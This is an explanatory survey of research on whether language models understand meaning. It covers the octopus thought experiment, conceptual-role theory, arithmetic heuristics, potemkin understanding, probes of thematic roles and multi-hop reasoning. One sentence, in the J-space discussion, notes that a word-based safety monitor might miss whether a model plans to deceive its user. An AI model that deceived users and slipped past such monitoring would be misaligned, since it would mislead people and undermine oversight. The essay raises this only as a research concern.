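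4. A sends instructions for building a coconut catapult and asks how B got on with it. O doesn't know what "rope" or "coconut" refers to. It answers "Cool idea, great job!", as B often did in similar exchanges. A finds this meaningful, but only because she supplies the meaning herself.
5. A bear attacks A. She has some sticks and asks how to turn them into a weapon, and O cannot help.

The last step is a prediction about behaviour. Bender and Koller gave A's plea to GPT-2, which replied, "You're not going to get away with this!" Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, report that language models now reliably pass short controlled Turing tests, in which a judge tries to tell the machine from a person.

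The argument applies only to training on pure form, so this does not refute it. Bender and Koller exempt systems that also learn from data in which people have labelled how texts relate to each other. They also accept that a system could learn something about what Java programs do from a collection that included unit tests, which pair inputs with expected outputs, although they think it would need help to recognise the tests. Today's assistants have trained on human ratings and on tasks with checkable answers, so they fall at least partly outside the argument.

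Bender and Koller's conceptual point still holds for base models even if the octopus gives good advice about sticks. Othello-GPT formed a working representation of the board from lists of moves, but nothing in those lists distinguishes a wooden board with discs from any other system with the same structure. Accurate prediction can require a model to represent structure, but Bender and Koller ask for a link between that structure and particular things.

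### Meaning as a role among other concepts

Piantadosi and Hill (2022), in *Meaning without reference in large language models*, deny that meaning depends on reference to things in the world. "Justice" has no object that anyone could point to, and "perpetual motion machine" cannot have one, yet both are meaningful. Even the meaning of "postage stamp" doesn't depend on the stamps people have seen, since a stamp could be made of clear glass, be larger than a house or exist only online. Roughly, something is a stamp if you pay for it and attach it to a letter to have the letter delivered. On this theory, a word's meaning is its *conceptual role*, which consists of its relations to other concepts. For "postage stamp", these include payment, letters and delivery.

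Text contains evidence about these roles because people used the concepts when they wrote it. Piantadosi and Hill compare this to working out a theory of gravity from the motion of the moon. They cite a study in which a model trained on text recovered important parts of the geometry of colour, such as which colours are close to each other. In another study, a few examples connecting words to the world were enough for language models to line up the rest of their structure with it. This suggests that the octopus may not lack much. If someone showed it a few labelled objects, it might be able to work out which of the others is a coconut.

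On the conceptual-role account, the octopus has part of the concept of a coconut but lacks other parts, such as what coconuts look like. Similarly, people had a concept of water before they knew it was H₂O. Piantadosi and Hill treat reference as one optional part of a concept's role, and they do not claim that models have complete human concepts.

Millière and Buckner list several objections to conceptual role theory. Ned Block, a philosopher who helped to develop the theory, was unsure whether conceptual role is meaning or only helps to determine it. If every connection contributes to meaning, changing one belief could change the meaning of every word. Block's version also required roles to connect perception to action, and a language model has neither in any straightforward sense.

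### How a model's words could refer

Other philosophers accept that reference matters but argue that a model's words can refer. In Saul Kripke's theory, a name refers through a chain of uses that leads back to when someone introduced it. People can refer to the mathematician Peano even if they know almost nothing about him or believe falsehoods about him. Millière and Buckner report that Mandelkern and Linzen argue that models could inherit reference this way, because their training text comes from people whose words already belong to such chains.

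Kripke required speakers to intend to use a name as the people they learned it from did, but it is unclear whether a model can intend anything. Koch replies that designing language models to reproduce past usage serves the same function as the intention. Pepp drops the requirement. Lederman and Mahowald treat models as a cultural technology whose output inherits its meaning from human text. They also point out that this idea faces a problem because models seem able to name new things, such as parts of a picture they have just drawn with text characters, and those names have no earlier chain of use.

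If one of these accounts is right, "coconut" refers to coconuts even when the octopus sends it. But a photocopy of a letter also refers to whatever the letter is about, although the photocopier does not understand it. A model's words could likewise inherit reference, and so have meaning, without the model understanding them. The conceptual-role account, however, concerns the model itself, and Piantadosi and Hill say that only examining its internal states can show which roles it has learned.

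Some sceptics argue that because models are trained to predict tokens, token prediction is all they do. Millière and Buckner call this the *redescription fallacy*, because it mistakes the goal of training for a full description of the resulting system. Kelly, in *Beyond Pattern Matching*, compares it to calling a river "just gravity acting on water", which is true but does not explain why the river carves the particular valley it does.

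### Arithmetic by many narrow rules

The empirical case is easiest to test in arithmetic, because arithmetic has a general method and researchers can check whether a model uses it. *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues, 2024) studied four base models, mainly Llama3-8B, on prompts such as "226 − 68 =". Llama3's tokenizer doesn't split numbers up to 1,000, so the answer is a single token.

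Activation patching showed that a few attention heads copy the two numbers and the operator to the last position, where MLPs in the second half of the stack produce the answer. About 200 neurons per layer, or 1.5%, are enough to produce it. Most of them respond to a simple pattern in the numbers, such as an even first number. Another is active for subtractions whose result lies between 150 and 180, and it raises the logits of the numbers in that range.

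A made-up example shows how such rules can produce an exact answer. Suppose one neuron favours results from 150 to 180, another those that end in 8, and a third those below 165. Only 158, 168 and 178 fit the first two rules, and of these only 158 fits the third.

Nikankin and colleagues assigned 91% of the important neurons to a recognisable type of rule. When they switched off all neurons of one type, accuracy on problems where the rule applied fell by an average of 29 percentage points, from about 95%, and it fell less on other problems. In Pythia-6.9B, switching off the 25 neurons per layer that best matched a given problem reduced accuracy to nearly zero at every stage of training they examined. They conclude that the models use a "bag of heuristics" rather than a robust algorithm or memorised answers.

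The made-up example also shows why the contrast with an algorithm is less sharp than it sounds. If you know a number's last digit and its approximate size, you know the number. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay et al., 2026) found that Llama-3.1-8B adds in much this way. To answer "What month is six months after August?", the model adds 6 and 8 to get 14, then converts 14 into February. The same 28 neurons in layer 18 do the adding for months, weekdays, hours and plain sums. They form groups, and each group tracks the sum in cycles of a fixed length, such as 2, 5 or 10. The cycle of length 10 gives the last digit.

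To test this, Feucht and colleagues copied the part of the hidden state that encodes the sum from "6 + 8 =" into questions about months, and the model usually answered "February". They also copied from questions about months into plain sums. Even when the model had answered the month question wrongly, this revealed the correct sum in 63% of cases (for example, 30 for "twenty months after October"). The model often adds correctly but then fails to convert the sum into a month.

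A mechanism that serves four tasks is more general than a narrow rule, but it has clear limits. The same model cannot do explicit arithmetic modulo 12, which is essentially what a question about months requires. *Addition in Four Movements* (2025) describes researchers as divided between those who find algorithms in such models and those who find heuristics. But the mechanisms in the two studies overlap, so the dispute is partly about when a set of rules that work together counts as an algorithm.

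Narrow rules can together form a model of the subject matter. Nikankin and colleagues mention an analysis that found many heuristics in Othello-GPT too. This is compatible with the intervention experiments, since the network may use many such rules to compute its representation of the board.

### Correct definitions, wrong applications

If someone can define a haiku correctly, we normally assume they can recognise one. *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) explains why this assumption holds for people and may fail for models. In the paper, an interpretation of a concept is a function $f$ that marks every relevant string as valid or invalid, and $f^*$ is the correct interpretation. People misunderstand concepts in a limited number of ways. Someone who thinks the middle line of a haiku has eight syllables will get both the definition and the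 examples wrong. A small set of questions, called a *keystone*, is therefore enough to identify people who have $f^*$.

A model may go wrong in ways that people never do. It has *potemkin understanding* if $f(x) = f^*(x)$ for every question $x$ in the keystone but $f(x) \neq f^*(x)$ for some question outside it. The name comes from the fake villages that Potemkin is said to have built to impress visitors.

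Mancoridis and colleagues tested seven models on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and the psychology of bias. The models defined the concepts correctly 94.2% of the time. Each model then had to apply the concepts it had defined correctly by classifying examples, producing an example that met certain constraints, and editing an example so that it did or did not fit the concept. The models failed at producing examples 40% of the time, and at editing them equally often. About 28% of their classifications were wrong, compared with 50% for guessing. Mancoridis and colleagues report this as 0.55 because they double the error rate so that 1 stands for guessing.

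In another test, a model produced an example of a concept and then judged, in a separate query, whether the example fit the concept. Without the doubling, GPT-4o contradicted itself 32% of the time, and o3-mini, which reasons before it answers, only about 1.5%. But o3-mini did worse than GPT-4o on a third test, in which models answered an exam question correctly, made up related questions, answered those and graded their own answers. So reasoning before answering did not remove the problem in general.

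The LessWrong post *Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper* objects that people can also define concepts they cannot apply, and that the doubling makes the numbers look worse. Mancoridis and colleagues answer the first objection only with examples of mistakes they think a person who understood the concept would not make. They report no human scores, so their study does not show how much larger the gap between defining and applying a concept is in models than in people. It does show that a correct definition was poor evidence that these models could use a concept.

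### What still fails in 2026

The seven models date from 2024 and early 2025, so their error rates are weak evidence about current ones. *Competence-Based Evaluation of Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Jiang and Zhai, 2026) provides newer evidence. Each problem describes a line of people in randomly ordered sentences, one for each pair of neighbours ("Amy is in front of Bob"). The question is whether the person at one end is in front of the person at the other. A second version of each problem turns some of the sentences round ("Bob is behind Amy") without changing the answer.

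For lines of 4 to 1,024 people, GPT-5.4 at its highest reasoning effort answered 99.9% of the original problems and 99.4% of the reworded ones correctly. Without reasoning, it scored 77% and 83%. In a separate set with 2,048 people, the high-effort scores were 94% and 65%. Jiang and Zhai also changed the wording of the problems in that set, so length alone may not explain the drop. A person without notes would also struggle with 2,047 sentences, but the task allows a shortcut. The person at the front is in front of someone and behind no one, so a single sentence about Amy settles the question. A system that reliably applied this rule would not have a 29-point gap between equivalent texts.

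Reasoning therefore removes most but not all of this failure. Wording mattered more for models that answer without reasoning. When Jiang and Zhai changed "in front of" and "behind" to "left of" and "right of", GPT-4.1's accuracy fell from 93% to 71%. It answered "yes" 78% of the time, although "yes" was correct only half the time. OpenAI has since released stronger models than either of these.

AI systems have proved theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades. These proofs rule out memorisation as a general explanation, because there was no proof to memorise. Millière and Buckner describe a more careful sceptical view, that models succeed only on problems close to their training examples. The proofs are strong evidence against this view too.

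A reasoning model can, however, write long drafts and discard those that fail, so a finished proof is weak evidence of what one pass through the layers computes. It also doesn't refute Bender and Koller's conceptual argument, because a proof-checking program accepts a proof for its form, and nothing in the proof has to refer to an object in the world. Success on hard problems also doesn't show that the same system is reliable on easy ones. That inference is natural for people, but Mancoridis and colleagues warn against inferences of this kind.

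### Knowing a language and using it

Some of the disagreement arises because people have different abilities in mind. *Dissociating Language and Thought in Large Language Models* (Mahowald, Ivanova and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes two. *Formal linguistic competence* is knowledge of a language's rules and regularities, such as knowing that "a days" is wrong while "a beautiful five days in New York" is fine. *Functional linguistic competence* is the ability to use language in the world, which draws on reasoning, knowledge of facts, keeping track of a situation, and understanding other people.

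The distinction between language and thought comes from neuroscience. In brain scans, a network of areas responds when people read or hear sentences but not when they do arithmetic, solve logic problems or read computer code. People with global aphasia have lost almost all language after brain damage, yet some of them can still play chess, calculate and reason about causes. Mahowald and colleagues use this evidence to reject the common inferences that a system that writes fluently must think well and that one that thinks poorly must be a bad model of language.

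Choosing "are" after "The keys to the cabinet" is evidence only of formal competence. Noticing that a forecast for Thursday doesn't support a conclusion about Friday requires functional competence. In 2024, Mahowald and colleagues judged that models were close to human level in formal competence in English but patchy in functional competence. Their judgement about functional competence is out of date for mathematics and formal reasoning.

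Their explanation may have held up better. They argue that predicting the next word is enough to master the formal side but not necessarily the functional side, and that developers have therefore added other kinds of training. Much of the later progress came with such training, although models and datasets also changed. The brain evidence comes from people, so it does not show that a transformer keeps the two abilities separate.

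### Three kinds of understanding in one model

Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, take a position between the sceptics and their opponents. They start from the idea, common in philosophy, that to understand something is to grasp how its parts are connected. They then distinguish three kinds of understanding by what a model connects, and tie each to a form of internal organisation:

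- *Conceptual understanding* connects different descriptions of the same thing. The model does this with a *feature*, a direction in its hidden states that is active for all of them.
- *State-of-the-world understanding* connects features into facts, such as that Michael Jordan is a basketball player, and keeps track of changes in the world.
- *Principled understanding* connects many facts through a rule. In place of separate memorised cases, the model has a compact circuit that covers them all.

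Their main example of a feature comes from Claude 3 Sonnet, a model Anthropic released in 2024. Researchers at the company found a feature that responded to descriptions of the Golden Gate Bridge in many languages and to pictures of it. Its activity peaked only when the bridge was the topic. When the researchers forced the feature to ten times its normal maximum and asked the model about its physical form, the model answered that it was the Golden Gate Bridge. So the feature carries information about the bridge and affects what the model writes.

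On this scheme, Othello-GPT's board would count as state-of-the-world understanding, and Llama's addition mechanism is a candidate for principled understanding. There is less evidence for this third kind than for the first. The clearest cases are small networks trained on a single task such as modular addition, and Nikankin and colleagues doubt that these findings extend to general-purpose models.

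Beckmann and Queloz accept much of the empirical sceptics' evidence. Models also store passages word for word, learn which words tend to follow which, and use shallow correlations. These mechanisms remain when a better one develops, and several can work on the same task in parallel. So whether a model understands depends on which mechanisms produce its answers on a particular task. This would explain why a model can be right about one wording and wrong about another. But Jiang and Zhai did not look inside the models they tested, so their results cannot confirm that explanation.

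### Disagreements about facts and about the word

*Machine understanding* (Chen, Grimm and colleagues, 2026) shows how people can agree on every fact about two programs and still disagree about which understands better, so that no further test would settle the question. Its example is two imaginary programs that predict how far an object falls in a given time. LOOK-UP contains a table of past measurements and gets 83% of the test questions right. EQUATION computes $d = \tfrac{1}{2} g t^2$ but ignores air resistance, and gets 76% right. LOOK-UP may understand falling objects better on an *ability-based* account, because it performs better, but EQUATION does on a *model-based* account, because of its internal structure.

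Either account can also require that the system acquired its abilities in the right way, or that it has conscious experience. Beckmann and Queloz give a model-based account that does not require experience. Bender and Koller's demand for contact with real coconuts resembles a requirement about how the system acquired its abilities. Chen and colleagues also recommend saying exactly which system is meant. A model that can use a proof checker may understand a theorem in a sense that the model alone does not.

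Bender and Koller disagree with Piantadosi and Hill mostly about the word "meaning". Both sides agree that an octopus with no experience of coconuts could not pick one out, but they disagree about whether it therefore lacks the whole meaning of "coconut" or only part of it. By contrast, these questions are factual: how far Llama's addition mechanism generalises, how often current models misapply concepts they can define, and whether people do so less often.

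Millière and Buckner hold that an internal state represents something only if it carries information about that thing, the model uses the information, and the state can be wrong. A state can be wrong only if its function is to track that thing, and on many theories such functions come from a history of selection. Beckmann and Queloz suggest that training is such a history. Millière and Buckner object that next-token prediction seems to select states for tracking text rather than the world, although later training on human preferences might select for tracking the world. Experiments on a model cannot settle this disagreement alone, because it also depends on what gives a state its function.

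Once researchers have a theory of function, though, they can use it to design tests. Suppose a model writes a plural verb after a singular subject. Millière and Buckner propose checking whether a probe reads the subject as plural at that point and, if it does, changing the hidden state until the probe reads it as singular. If the model then writes the singular verb, that is good evidence that it had represented the subject wrongly, rather than represented it correctly and failed to use the information.

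## Whether models represent who did what to whom and which claim supports which

Turning the active sentence "The lawyer sued the doctor" into the passive "The doctor was sued by the lawyer" makes the doctor the subject, but the lawyer is still the agent (the one who sues) and the doctor is still the patient (the one who is sued). Linguists call agent and patient *thematic roles*. To assign them correctly here, a model has to combine the order of the nouns with the form of the verb.

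If layers build up meaning from syntax, some hidden state should represent the lawyer as the one who sued, however the sentence is phrased. But a model can often guess the roles from the meanings of the words alone, as in "The dog ate the biscuit". Tenney and colleagues could predict semantic roles from BERT's hidden states, but they used ordinary text, where such guesses often work.

### Same words, opposite roles

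Denning, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Models know who did what to whom?*, used sentences in which either person could plausibly be the agent. They wrote 94 base sentences, such as "The lawyer saved the author", and made four variants of each:

| | Active | Passive |
|---|---|---|
| Same roles | The attorney rescued the writer | The author was saved by the lawyer |
| Reversed roles | The author saved the lawyer | The attorney was rescued by the writer |

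Two of these variants reuse the words of the base sentence. The passive "The author was saved by the lawyer" changes the syntax but keeps the roles. "The author saved the lawyer" swaps the two nouns, which reverses the roles without changing the syntax. If hidden states mainly reflected who did what to whom, the passive sentence should be closer to the base sentence than the role-reversed one.

The researchers ran the sentences through BERT, GPT-2 small, Llama 2 (7 billion parameters) and Persimmon (8 billion). They took each sentence's hidden state at the full stop (in BERT, at a special token that stands for the whole sentence) and computed its cosine similarity to the base sentence's hidden state. In all four models, the sentence with reversed roles was closer to the base sentence than the passive one was. The effect was weakest in Llama 2, but even there it would appear in an estimated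 77–91% of such sentence sets.

People showed the opposite pattern on the same sentences. When 120 participants rated pairs for similarity from 1 to 100, they rated the passive sentence about as close to the base sentence as the version with near-synonyms. They rated "The author saved the lawyer" no closer to the base sentence than the version that changed the words, the syntax and the roles.

The comparison between people and models is rough, because similarity between whole hidden states can miss a property that is easy to read from them. Suppose a hidden state has a squared length of 100. Of this, 20 encodes active or passive, 1 encodes which person is the agent, and the other 79 stays the same. If changing a property flips the sign of its component, the cosine similarities to the base sentence are

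$$\text{roles reversed: } \frac{79 + 20 - 1}{100} = 0.98, \qquad \text{made passive: } \frac{79 - 20 + 1}{100} = 0.60$$

Similarity would then follow syntax almost entirely, yet a probe could read the roles perfectly from the small component.

Denning and colleagues therefore also searched for roles in subsets of the hidden units. They wrote 1,200 sentences in 12 constructions, from "The man gave the woman the milk" to "It was the milk that was given to the woman by the man". A linear classifier took the hidden states of two sentences and predicted whether their roles matched. They trained it on ten constructions and tested it on the other two. Accuracy was mostly below 0.6, where 0.5 is chance. The best layer, in GPT-2, averaged between 0.59 and 0.67, but its accuracy ranged from 0.32 to 0.995 depending on which constructions they held out. This is poor evidence for a representation of roles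 that works across constructions. However, the classifier's task was harder than an ordinary probe's, because it had to compare two sentences rather than label one.

The attention weights in BERT were more informative. A classifier could tell matching from reversed roles with 79% accuracy using the weights of a single head in layer 11. In most constructions, the verb attended more to the agent than to the patient, whichever was the subject. The test requires attention in both directions, so Denning and colleagues could not run it on the three next-token models. They also did not switch the head off to see whether BERT's predictions depend on it.

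They conclude that predicting words is enough for a model to extract thematic roles, but that these roles shape its representations less than they shape human judgements. They chose models that had not been trained on human feedback, to isolate the effect of word prediction. All four models date from 2018 to 2023 and are small by current standards.

### Roles in newer models

Similarity between hidden states doesn't always depend mainly on syntax. *The Semantic Hub Hypothesis* (2024) compared the hidden states of sentences with those of formal descriptions of their meaning. In 2,233 cases with two names, it also compared the sentence with a description that swapped the names. The sentences' hidden states were closer to those of the correct description. Shared vocabulary cannot explain the difference, because both descriptions contain the same words.

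Probes identify roles much more reliably in newer, larger models. In *A Bag of Concepts?*, Dawlah, McMillin and colleagues (2026) tested two base models, Qwen3.6-27B and Gemma-3-12B, and the instruction-tuned Gemma-3-27B-IT. They gave each model 2,400 sentences about a doctor and a nurse, a teacher and a student, or a driver and a passenger, varying the construction and which person came first. After each sentence they asked a question such as "Who treated someone?" and compared the probabilities the model assigned to the two people. The correct person received the higher probability 79% of the time with Qwen, 88% with Gemma-3-12B and 99% with Gemma-3-27B-IT.

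Dawlah and colleagues then trained linear probes about three quarters of the way through the model's layers. At the end of the sentence, the probes identified the role with 97.5–98.9% accuracy when tested on the same pair of nouns they were trained on. This is far better than anything Denning and colleagues found in hidden states, but accuracy fell to about 28%, well below chance, on a new pair of nouns. Dawlah and colleagues attribute this reversal to the set-up of the test, because it appeared in every part of the hidden state they examined.

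The way a model stores pairings could explain part of this failure. In one scheme, called a *tensor product*, each combination of a noun and a role gets its own direction. A probe trained to separate "doctor as agent" from "nurse as agent" would then not transfer to a new pair, such as driver and passenger, and its accuracy there would be near chance. This would not explain accuracy below chance.

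At the noun itself, probes did transfer to new pairs, with 59–64% accuracy. Even a perfect probe could get only about 75% right, because half the nouns come first, before the words that reveal their role. The hidden states at "doctor" are identical in "The doctor treated the lawyer" and "The doctor was treated by the lawyer", because later words cannot affect them. The probes thus covered roughly 40–60% of the distance from chance to that limit, so these models seem to have some representation of roles that different nouns share.

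Dawlah and colleagues also asked which part of the hidden state contains the roles. Earlier work had identified a small part, the *J-space*, whose directions correspond to vocabulary items, much as the logit lens links hidden states to tokens. Probes identified roles with only 57–59% accuracy from the J-space, slightly worse than from a random part of the same size, but with 95–98% accuracy from the rest of the hidden state. So a tool that translates hidden states into words could show that a model is processing "lawyer", "doctor" and "sue" without showing who sued whom. The researchers worry that a safety monitor of this kind could not show whether the model plans to deceive the user or the user plans to deceive the model.

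The evidence that these models use information about roles is weaker than the evidence that they contain it. Removing the ten most active J-space directions at the noun lowered Gemma-3-27B-IT's accuracy on roles from 99% to 74%, while removing ten random directions had almost no effect. The model could still usually identify which person matched a professional cue, so the damage was fairly specific to roles. This drop is surprising because a probe can recover little about roles from that part of the hidden state. The other two models showed no damage specific to roles.

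In a second test, shifting hidden states along a fitted role direction changed which person two of the three models named. But it affected the contrast between agent and patient sentences no more than shifting them along the direction for a person not in the sentence. This negative result is inconclusive because a separate check on whether such edits were strong enough failed in all three models.

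Interventions on much smaller models have also had mixed results. *Emergent Semantic Role Understanding in Language Models* (2026) reports that removing the neurons most associated with agents harmed the performance of the smaller of four models but improved that of larger ones. Findings about such neurons in one model may therefore not apply to a larger model.

Aljaafari, Carvalho and Freitas (2025), in *Emergence and Localisation of Semantic Role Circuits in LLMs*, studied roles marked by prepositions in models with up to about a billion parameters. For example, "The courier delivered the package to the" calls for a goal, such as "office", while "The courier delivered the package with the" calls for an instrument, such as "truck". They estimated how much each connection between heads and MLPs contributed to the right continuation. In Pythia-1B, 20 components carried about 90% of the total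 contribution for each role, though some of this concentration arose because they had kept only the 200 strongest connections. A model can also get these sentences right by learning which nouns follow "delivered the package with the", without representing instruments in general. They did not test agent and patient in reversible sentences, where such word associations don't give away the answer.

### "John promised Mary to leave"

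In the tests by Dawlah and colleagues, Qwen named the right agent 79% of the time, while a probe identified the role correctly in 98.9% of cases. Lu and colleagues studied this kind of gap directly, using sentences that leave part of the meaning unstated. The person who is to leave is Mary in "John told Mary to leave" (which linguists call *object control*) but John in "John promised Mary to leave" (*subject control*). A model that always picks the nearest noun gets the first right and the second wrong.

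They measured accuracy in three ways on the same items:

- *Behaviour*: whether the model gives the right person a higher probability, either when answering a question or when choosing between two paraphrases.
- *Output map*: whether the right person scores higher when the logit lens is applied, at the layer where it works best.
- *Probe*: whether a linear classifier can identify the right person, again at the best layer.

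On average over both kinds of sentence, behaviour never beat the output map and the output map never beat the probe, in any of the seven models. The differences were largest for subject control. These are the results for two instruction-tuned Qwen models:

| Model and task | Behaviour | Probe |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B, question | 0.250 | 0.903 |
| Qwen3-0.6B, paraphrase | 0.500 | 0.903 |
| Qwen3-14B, question | 0.792 | 1.000 |
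| Qwen3-14B, paraphrase | 0.583 | 1.000 |

In the first row, the output map scored 0.667. The small model's behavioural score was well below the 0.5 expected from guessing, so it was probably following the nearest-noun rule much of the time. Lu and colleagues conclude that models can encode who is to leave even when such shortcuts determine their answers.

The sample is very small. The study has 48 items, 16 each in English, Chinese and German. Only 24 of them have subject control, so a score of 0.250 means 6 correct answers and 0.583 means 14. The gap varied by language. For Qwen3-0.6B, averaged over both kinds of sentence, it was 0.13 in English and 0.53 in Chinese.

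Further tests by Lu and colleagues weaken the two most striking comparisons, for different reasons. The probe for Qwen3-0.6B may have learned particular verbs, since all eight German subject-control sentences use the same one. When they tested probes on verbs missing from the training data, subject-control accuracy fell by at least 0.30 in the six smaller models. So it is doubtful that Qwen3-0.6B had encoded who was to leave.

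The 14-billion-parameter model passed that test. The score of one version of its probe fell only from 0.958 to 0.944 when verbs were held out. But the model's poor performance depended on the format of the task. When the choice task averaged over both orders of the options, the model scored 0.938 on subject control. So the strongest evidence that a model encoded the answer comes from a model that could usually answer correctly in that format.

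A probe may work on new verbs even if the hidden state doesn't link John with leaving. The answer is the first person named in every subject-control item and the second in every object-control item, so a probe can get them all right just by distinguishing promise-like verbs from tell-like verbs.

Lu and colleagues also pushed the hidden states along the direction that the probe had learned, which changed none of the answers they tracked. Replacing hidden states with those from other items did help. This helped most at or near the layer where the probe worked best in two base models, but ten layers later in two instruction-tuned models. A probe may therefore be able to read information about the answer well before that information reaches a form that the remaining layers can use, although the evidence comes from four models and few items.

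### Probe scores and grammatical behaviour

If probes measure what a model knows about grammar, models with better probe scores should make fewer grammatical errors. Agarwal, Jian and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanisms vs. Outcomes*, tested this in 32 models with up to 8 billion parameters.

They trained three kinds of syntax probe, including Hewitt and Manning's structural probe, and measured behaviour on BLiMP, a collection of 67 sets of 1,000 *minimal pairs*. A minimal pair is two sentences that differ in one small respect and only one of which is acceptable, such as "The keys to the cabinet are here" and "The keys to the cabinet is here". A model gets the pair right if it gives the acceptable sentence the higher probability.

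Structural-probe scores accounted for about 5% of the variation in accuracy across the models, which could be chance (*p* = 0.12). Scores from probes that had to identify the word each word depends on predicted accuracy no better. Agarwal and colleagues then looked at individual sentences in four difficult sets. Agreement depends on the link between subject and verb, so a model that relies on the probed tree should do better on sentences where the probe finds that link. In three of the four sets, for most models, the probe and the model either both succeeded or both failed on only about 40–60% of sentences.

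A correlation would have been hard to interpret anyway, because some models have better hidden states in general, which could raise both probe scores and accuracy even if the model never used the syntax that the probe found. Agarwal and colleagues therefore trained a *control probe* on the same hidden states to recover something other than syntax, namely how far apart two words are in GloVe, an older system that gives each word a single fixed vector. They compared only words with the same part of speech, so that the control could not benefit from grammatical categories.

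Two syntax probes did predict accuracy on one type of pair, agreement between pronouns such as "herself" and the nouns they refer to. But the control probe predicted accuracy on irregular word forms, which its training had nothing to do with, so an isolated correlation between a probe and a grammatical task may be a coincidence.

In another control, some researchers give every word an arbitrary label and train the same probe on those labels. If the probe does nearly as well on them as on the real labels, it can memorise words, so its success on the real labels is weak evidence about the model. Li and colleagues ran their Othello probes on an untrained network, which tests how much the probes can extract when the network has learned nothing. Holding out verbs, as Lu and colleagues did, tests whether the probe has learned individual words.

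Probes can also fail where the model succeeds. Diego-Simón and colleagues found that structural probes often link a verb to the noun next to it instead of its subject, such as "moves" to "cat" in "The mouse by the cat moves". Some of the mismatches that Agarwal and colleagues counted may be errors of this kind. A weak correlation across models also doesn't rule out that some individual models use the syntax a probe finds. But the result from Agarwal and colleagues does show that a high probe score is not a reliable substitute for testing behaviour.

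### Why readable information may go unused

A later layer responds only to some directions in the hidden state. Suppose $u$ is a direction that encodes the agent, with $r = +1$ if the lawyer sued and $r = -1$ if the doctor did, and $h'$ is the rest of the hidden state. If a later component multiplies the hidden state by a matrix $W$, it receives

$$W(h' + r\,u) = W h' + r\,W u$$

If $Wu = 0$, then ignoring the rescaling step, that component computes the same thing whoever sued. If this is true of every later component, $r$ has no effect on the output, even though a probe can read it perfectly. Such unused information is likely to exist because the residual stream keeps everything that later layers don't cancel.

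A component can also respond to the role but be outweighed by other components. In "John promised Mary to leave", one head might raise the logit of "John" by 2 while others raise the logit of "Mary" by 3 because "Mary" is closer to "leave". The model would then answer "Mary" although it had used the right information, and the answer alone wouldn't show whether it had. The model may also represent the event correctly but process the question incorrectly, which is why Denning and colleagues examined hidden states instead of asking about agents.

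Sometimes leaving information out of the output is correct. Wang, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models*, trained linear probes to distinguish ordinary English sentences from versions with words inserted, deleted or shuffled. The probes were better than the models' own sentence probabilities at separating good sentences from bad ones on standard tests of grammaticality, but worse at separating plausible sentences from implausible ones. A probe trained only on English for Gemma-2-9B also worked in Swedish, scoring 0.83 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, compared with 0.66 for the model's probabilities.

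These models seem to represent grammaticality separately from likelihood, although they are trained only to estimate likelihood. People often write sentences like "The key to the cabinets are on the table", so a model that predicts text well should give this mistake some probability even if its hidden states mark the sentence as ungrammatical.

There is clearer causal evidence that models use pairings they have read about. *Mixing Mechanisms* (2025) tested questions such as "Which box is the medicine in?" after a text that pairs items with boxes. Blocking attention from the last token to "medicine" in layers 11 to 16 reduced accuracy from 98% to 37%. Also blocking attention from the token after "medicine" reduced it to 6%.

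Blocking attention to "medicine" may also hide what the question is about, so this result alone does not show that the model lost the pairing. The researchers also swapped hidden states at the tokens for the paired items. The swaps affected which item the model retrieved, and they located one kind of signal in layers 6 to 12 and two others in layers 12 to 19. This shows that the model stores pairings in its hidden states and uses them later. However, linking the medicine to a box is simpler than working out who sued whom from a passive sentence.

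### From roles to arguments

Following an argument requires tracking how whole statements relate to each other. In the ferry example, the rule about storms and the forecast for Friday support the conclusion only when taken together. The experiments on roles and pairings provide no direct evidence that a model represents this relation or other relations between sentences, such as cause and contrast.

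Researchers could easily mistake a shortcut for a representation of which claim supports which. A probe trained to find conclusions could rely on the word "so", which would still be there if the forecast were for Thursday and no longer supported the conclusion. Activation patching could show that the model's output depends on the day in the forecast, but a model that only checked whether the forecast and the conclusion name the same day would give the same result. A better test would also include a version that begins "The ferry sails only in a storm". The days still match and nearly all the words are the same, but the premises no longer support the conclusion. Reversing agent and patient is the equivalent test for roles.

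Syllogisms make such tests easier to control, because whether the conclusion follows depends only on the form. Compare these two:

1. All cats are mammals. All mammals are animals. So all cats are animals.
2. All cats are animals. All mammals are animals. So all cats are mammals.

Every statement in both arguments is true, but only the first conclusion follows from its premises. A model that labels both valid may be relying on facts about cats from its training. Replacing the nouns with invented words prevents it from using those facts.

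In *Reasoning circuits in language models*, Kim, Valentino and Freitas (2025) examine the mechanisms behind syllogistic inference. They address a dispute over whether models learn systematic principles of inference or exploit superficial patterns in their training data. Correct answers alone cannot settle the dispute, because a model can often reach the right conclusion either way, as Jiang and Zhai's reworded problems suggest.

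A complete account of syllogisms would still leave much of ordinary argument unexplained, because a syllogism states all its premises in a fixed form and ordinary arguments often don't. The ferry argument leaves out that the ferry is the only practical way home, and a reader has to supply this premise to see why the forecast matters. A model that follows the argument must also supply it, so a test would need to find the missing premise in the model's hidden states and show that changing it changes the conclusion.

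## Whether later layers build on the results of earlier ones

Following an argument means using one result to reach the next. Answering a *multi-hop question* also requires this, but is simpler and easier to study. To complete "The spouse of the performer of *Imagine* is", a model can connect the song to John Lennon and then Lennon to Yoko Ono. Each of these facts is a hop, and Lennon, whom the question never names, is the *bridge entity*.

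Multi-hop questions are a good test of the two views of depth, because nobody can look up Lennon's wife without first working out that the question is about Lennon. If a model does both lookups in a single pass, the second has to happen in a later layer and use the result of the first. Layers that only corrected the same guess could not do this. (In these experiments the model has to answer at once, without writing out the steps.)

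A correct answer alone doesn't show that later layers built on the results of earlier ones. "Imagine" and "Yoko Ono" often occur together in text, so a model could link them without first identifying Lennon.

### Recalling the bridge entity and using it

In *Do Large Language Models Latently Perform Multi-Hop Reasoning?*, Yang, Gribovskaya and colleagues (2024) tested the two hops separately in Llama 2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters. Their 45,595 prompts, of 52 types, included "The mother of the singer of 'Superstition' is", where the bridge entity is Stevie Wonder.

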